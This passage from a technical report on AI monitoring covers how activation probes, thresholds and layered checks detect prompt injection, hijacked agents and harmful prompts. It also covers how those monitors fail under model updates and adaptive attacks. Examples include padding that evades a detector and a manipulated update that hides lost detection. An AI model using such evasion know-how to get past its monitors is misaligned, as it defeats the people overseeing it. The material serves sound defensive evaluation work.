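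### From a score to an alarm policy

Before a monitor can raise alarms, someone has to decide what counts as one case and where to set the threshold. Gao tested whether activation probes could support such an alarm policy in four tasks: recognising high-stakes inputs, and predicting whether a model would refuse a request, whether an agent would carry out planted instructions, and whether a web agent would fail its task.

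For each setting, Gao used separate harmless cases to choose thresholds that should allow at most 5% or 10% false alarms, with 95% confidence. The target, also fixed in advance, was to detect at least 80% of the positive cases at both thresholds. These are the results (%) for monitors that combined activations with the visible text:

| Setting | AUROC | Detected, 5% limit | False alarms, 5% limit | Detected, 10% limit | False alarms, 10% limit |
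|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | 95.7 | 64.2 | 0.7 | 74.2 | 2.3 |
| Refusals | 93.5 | 71.9 | 2.4 | 78.2 | 9.1 |
| Planted instructions | 79.9 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 57.9 | 20.0 |
| Web-agent failures | 87.1 | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |

None of the monitors met the target, but they failed for different reasons. In the first two settings, the false alarm rates stayed within their limits, but the monitors missed too many cases. With planted instructions, the 10% threshold produced twice as many false alarms as intended, and the monitor that used activations alone wrongly flagged 14 of 75 cases. If the test cases had come from the same distribution as the cases used to set the threshold, a result that bad would have had about a 0.2% chance of occurring, so the threshold probably didn't transfer to the new tasks.

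The probe mentioned earlier, which caught none of 38 unsafe cases despite an AUROC of 92.2%, also comes from the planted-instruction setting. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the AUROC is calculated over single attempts by the agent and the detection rate over whole cases, each with up to ten attempts. The sample is also small. Catching none of 38 is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 8%, though even that would be far too low to rely on.

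Gao counts whole cases because false alarms accumulate over a task. If each of ten steps has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$. Steps in the same task usually aren't independent, so the true figure could be from 5% to 50%, and a developer has to measure it on complete tasks.

The web-agent monitor had no threshold because there were too few harmless cases to set one. If a developer sets the threshold at the highest score among $m$ independent harmless cases, the chance that the actual false alarm rate exceeds $\alpha$ is at most $(1-\alpha)^m$. To keep that chance below 5% when $\alpha$ is 5%, the developer needs 59 cases, and Gao had 23. By the same formula, an $\alpha$ of 0.1% requires 2,995 cases and an $\alpha$ of 0.001% requires about 300,000. These cases also have to resemble the traffic the monitor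 will receive later.

### When the model changes under the monitor

A threshold can also stop working after deployment. A model update changes the activations that a probe reads, which can change the monitor's false alarm and detection rates even if its threshold stays the same.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes to flag harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced the model with a newer version, kept the probe and threshold fixed, and ran the same prompts again. They did this for 16 updates of public models and tested two of them on a second dataset as well, for 18 comparisons in total.

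The false alarm rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by more than half in one. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came from replacing the base version of Mistral-7B with its instruction-tuned version. The probe's AUROC fell by only 0.6 points in that case, and no other comparison had a larger change in AUROC. The one sharp fall in false alarms came from an update between two instruction-tuned versions of the same model, where AUROC went from 97.8% to 97.3%. The detection rate also dropped, from 73.8% to 36.5%, so an operator who saw only that there were fewer alarms might have thought the monitor had improved.

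AUROC misses these changes because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution. A threshold that flags 1% of them is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. If an update raises every score by one standard deviation, the threshold is only 1.33 above the new mean and flags 9.2% of harmless prompts. The scores of harmful prompts rise by the same amount, so the ranking and the AUROC stay the same. Real updates also change the spread of the scores, and Shire and Kim could explain most of the drift by changes in the mean and spread.

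The study compared several ways of detecting the damage on 156 combinations of update, dataset and network layer. A case counted as damaged if its false alarm rate had at least doubled or had fallen to half or less.

| Check after the update | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC has fallen by 5 points or is below 70% | 1.9% | 100% |
| False alarm rate, estimated from the mean and spread of trusted prompts' scores | 91.8% | 89.8% |
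| False alarm rate, counted on the same trusted prompts | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the same prompts' scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The trusted prompts are the harmless ones originally used to set the threshold, so these checks need no new labels. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which Leong used to watch for drift, raises many unnecessary alarms here because it responds to changes anywhere in the distribution, including those that barely affect scores near the threshold.

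A developer can repair the false alarm rate by setting a new threshold on the trusted prompts. In the first nine comparisons, this brought the rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The repair didn't always restore detection. For the Mistral-7B update, the detection rate was 39.6% before the update and 35.1% after the repair. The trusted prompts also need protection from tampering. When ten of the 1,000 were high-scoring harmful prompts, the new threshold was so high that the probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

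It is less clear how often ordinary updates cause such damage. Eight of the ten large rises came from the first nine comparisons, which mostly replaced a base model with an instruction-tuned one and gave both models raw prompts without the usual chat format. Few developers would make that change while keeping the same monitor in use. In the other nine comparisons, which are closer to routine updates, three thresholds failed, and averaging the activations differently changed which thresholds failed. The evidence is strong that AUROC is the wrong check, but it doesn't give a failure rate for frontier models, because all the models tested had at most nine billion parameters.

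### What a better test would contain

No single addition would fix these problems, because each part of a test answers a different question.

| Part of the test | What a good result would establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Outliers that people have inspected | The errors counted are real errors | Kinds of outlier that nobody collected |
| Normal controls matched in source, length and format | The monitor isn't relying on those differences | Other accidental differences |
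| Separate results for each type of outlier | Which types the monitor handles | How common each type will be |
| The worst result over all types | How bad performance gets among the tested types | How bad it gets on other types |
| Simple pass-or-fail inputs, like the unit tests for images | The monitor lacks certain gross faults | Difficult or disguised inputs |
| A threshold fixed before the test | The error rates the monitor would have had on this data | Whether those rates hold on other traffic |
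| A retest after each model update | Whether the known error rates have changed | New kinds of failure |

A test should report results on ordinary traffic as well as on matched controls, which make the test harder. Matched controls help show what the detector responds to, but ordinary traffic is needed to estimate how many alarms to expect. The AgentDrift detector that Abbasi and colleagues trained wrongly flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of deliberately difficult ones. With attacks in 2% of sessions, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were difficult.

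Complete matching is hard, so a test also needs data from another source. Detectors trained on AgentDrift had AUROCs between 47% and 52% on AgentDojo, a separate benchmark of hijacked agents. The same kinds of detector reached 74% to 99.6% when trained on AgentDojo itself. But a rule that searched for five fixed phrases reached 99.8% there, which suggests that a detector can score highly on AgentDojo without recognising a hijacked agent. AlignmentCheck, which uses a language model to judge whether each of the agent's actions serves the user's request, reached 93.0% without training on either benchmark. But if 2% of sessions were attacks, only 9.6% of AlignmentCheck's alarms would be real when it used an open model and its standard decision rule.

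Separate results for each type can change how we interpret an average. On a pretrained vision transformer, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that maximum logit had a better average than MSP on NINCO mainly because it did better on the easier classes, and that it had no advantage on the hardest ones. In Gao's planted-instruction test, both false alarms from the text-based monitor at the 5% threshold came from tasks that involved Slack, a workplace messaging service. The false alarm rate was 14.3% on those tasks, compared with 2.7% overall.

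Small samples make the worst result look worse than it is. If a monitor misses exactly 10% of every type, and a test has 64 types with 50 examples each, the worst type's measured miss rate will typically be about 20%. Developers should therefore collect more examples of the worst types and test again before drawing conclusions.

Fixing the threshold in advance prevents a developer from choosing one that makes the results look better, but it can't ensure that the threshold will work on data unlike the training data. When Abbasi and colleagues left one kind of agent work, such as email or coding, out of training, the same AgentDrift detector's false alarm rate on that work rose from between 12% and 32% to between 50% and 72%.

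Retesting should include harmful examples as well as trusted harmless ones. Shire and Kim showed that a manipulated update could reduce detection of one category of harm while the AUROC check and the estimated false alarm rate looked normal. Testing on labelled harmful prompts from that category revealed the loss, but the researchers designed this check after seeing the attack.

Developers can measure false alarms by running a monitor silently on live traffic before it can block anything. Nearly all interactions are harmless, so the share it flags is close to its false alarm rate. Live traffic is much less useful for measuring misses. If ten interactions in a million are dangerous, a random sample of 10,000 contains 0.1 of them on average, so reviewing the sample would probably reveal no misses even if the monitor caught nothing. Estimates of detection rates will therefore still depend on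 attacks that people invented or happened to find.

Real attackers also adapt, unlike a fixed test set. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters of padding to the planted instructions, the AgentDrift detector's detection rate fell from 77.1% to 3.3%, because the detector relied heavily on the length of the text the agent received. They didn't check whether the padded attacks would still work on an agent. But a developer can look for this kind of weakness by changing whatever an attacker could change and checking whether the score moves.

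### Can an unreliable monitor still help?

A monitor can be worth running without passing all of these tests, because it need not be the only protection. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, explain the usual argument for defence in depth, which means combining several imperfect protections. If ten protections each fail 10% of the time, independently of one another, and harm occurs only when all ten fail, the probability of harm is one in ten billion. If they all fail in the same circumstances, the probability is 10%.

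Real layers fall between these extremes. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested checks on AI agents with 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4% of them and a language-model judge missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same action 1.4% of the time, and the actual rate was 1.3%. For two language-model judges that each missed 10.5%, independent errors would give a rate of 1.1%, but the actual rate was 5.2% because the judges tended to overlook the same actions.

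A layer's accuracy on its own poorly predicted what it added to the other layers. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's misses by a fifth, but caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 85.7% of the actions on its own, but caught a few that three judges had missed. This supports using an anomaly detector that does badly alone, provided its mistakes differ from those of the other layers. A detector and a probe that use the same activations might make the same mistakes.

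The false alarm rate a monitor can tolerate also depends on how its layers are arranged. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which a probe that uses little compute checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a larger classifier. During a month of silent testing on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. A false alarm rate near 5% would overwhelm human reviewers, but it is acceptable if a false alarm only triggers another automated check.

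Miss rates don't multiply in this cascade, because an attack that the probe accepts never reaches the classifier. A cascade saves money and reduces false alarms. To reduce misses, each layer must be able to stop an attack by itself, but then the layers' false alarms add up.

Cunningham and colleagues also had people attack the system for about 1,700 hours, and they found one serious weakness. This is better evidence than results on a fixed test set, because the attackers could adapt. But the system is designed to detect known dangers, mainly chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and its developers could train it on examples. We can infer little from this result about how well an anomaly detector would catch a danger nobody had thought of.

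For such a detector, the developer can at least compare the reviewers' work with a plausible benefit. Suppose the other layers miss two of the ten dangerous interactions each day, and an anomaly detector catches 30% of those at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Reviewers would check about 7,000 false alarms a week to find roughly four dangerous interactions. That could be worthwhile if the danger is a weapon, but not if it is spam. The 30% is a guess that no benchmark can confirm, so the developer shouldn't rely on the detector to justify weakening another layer.
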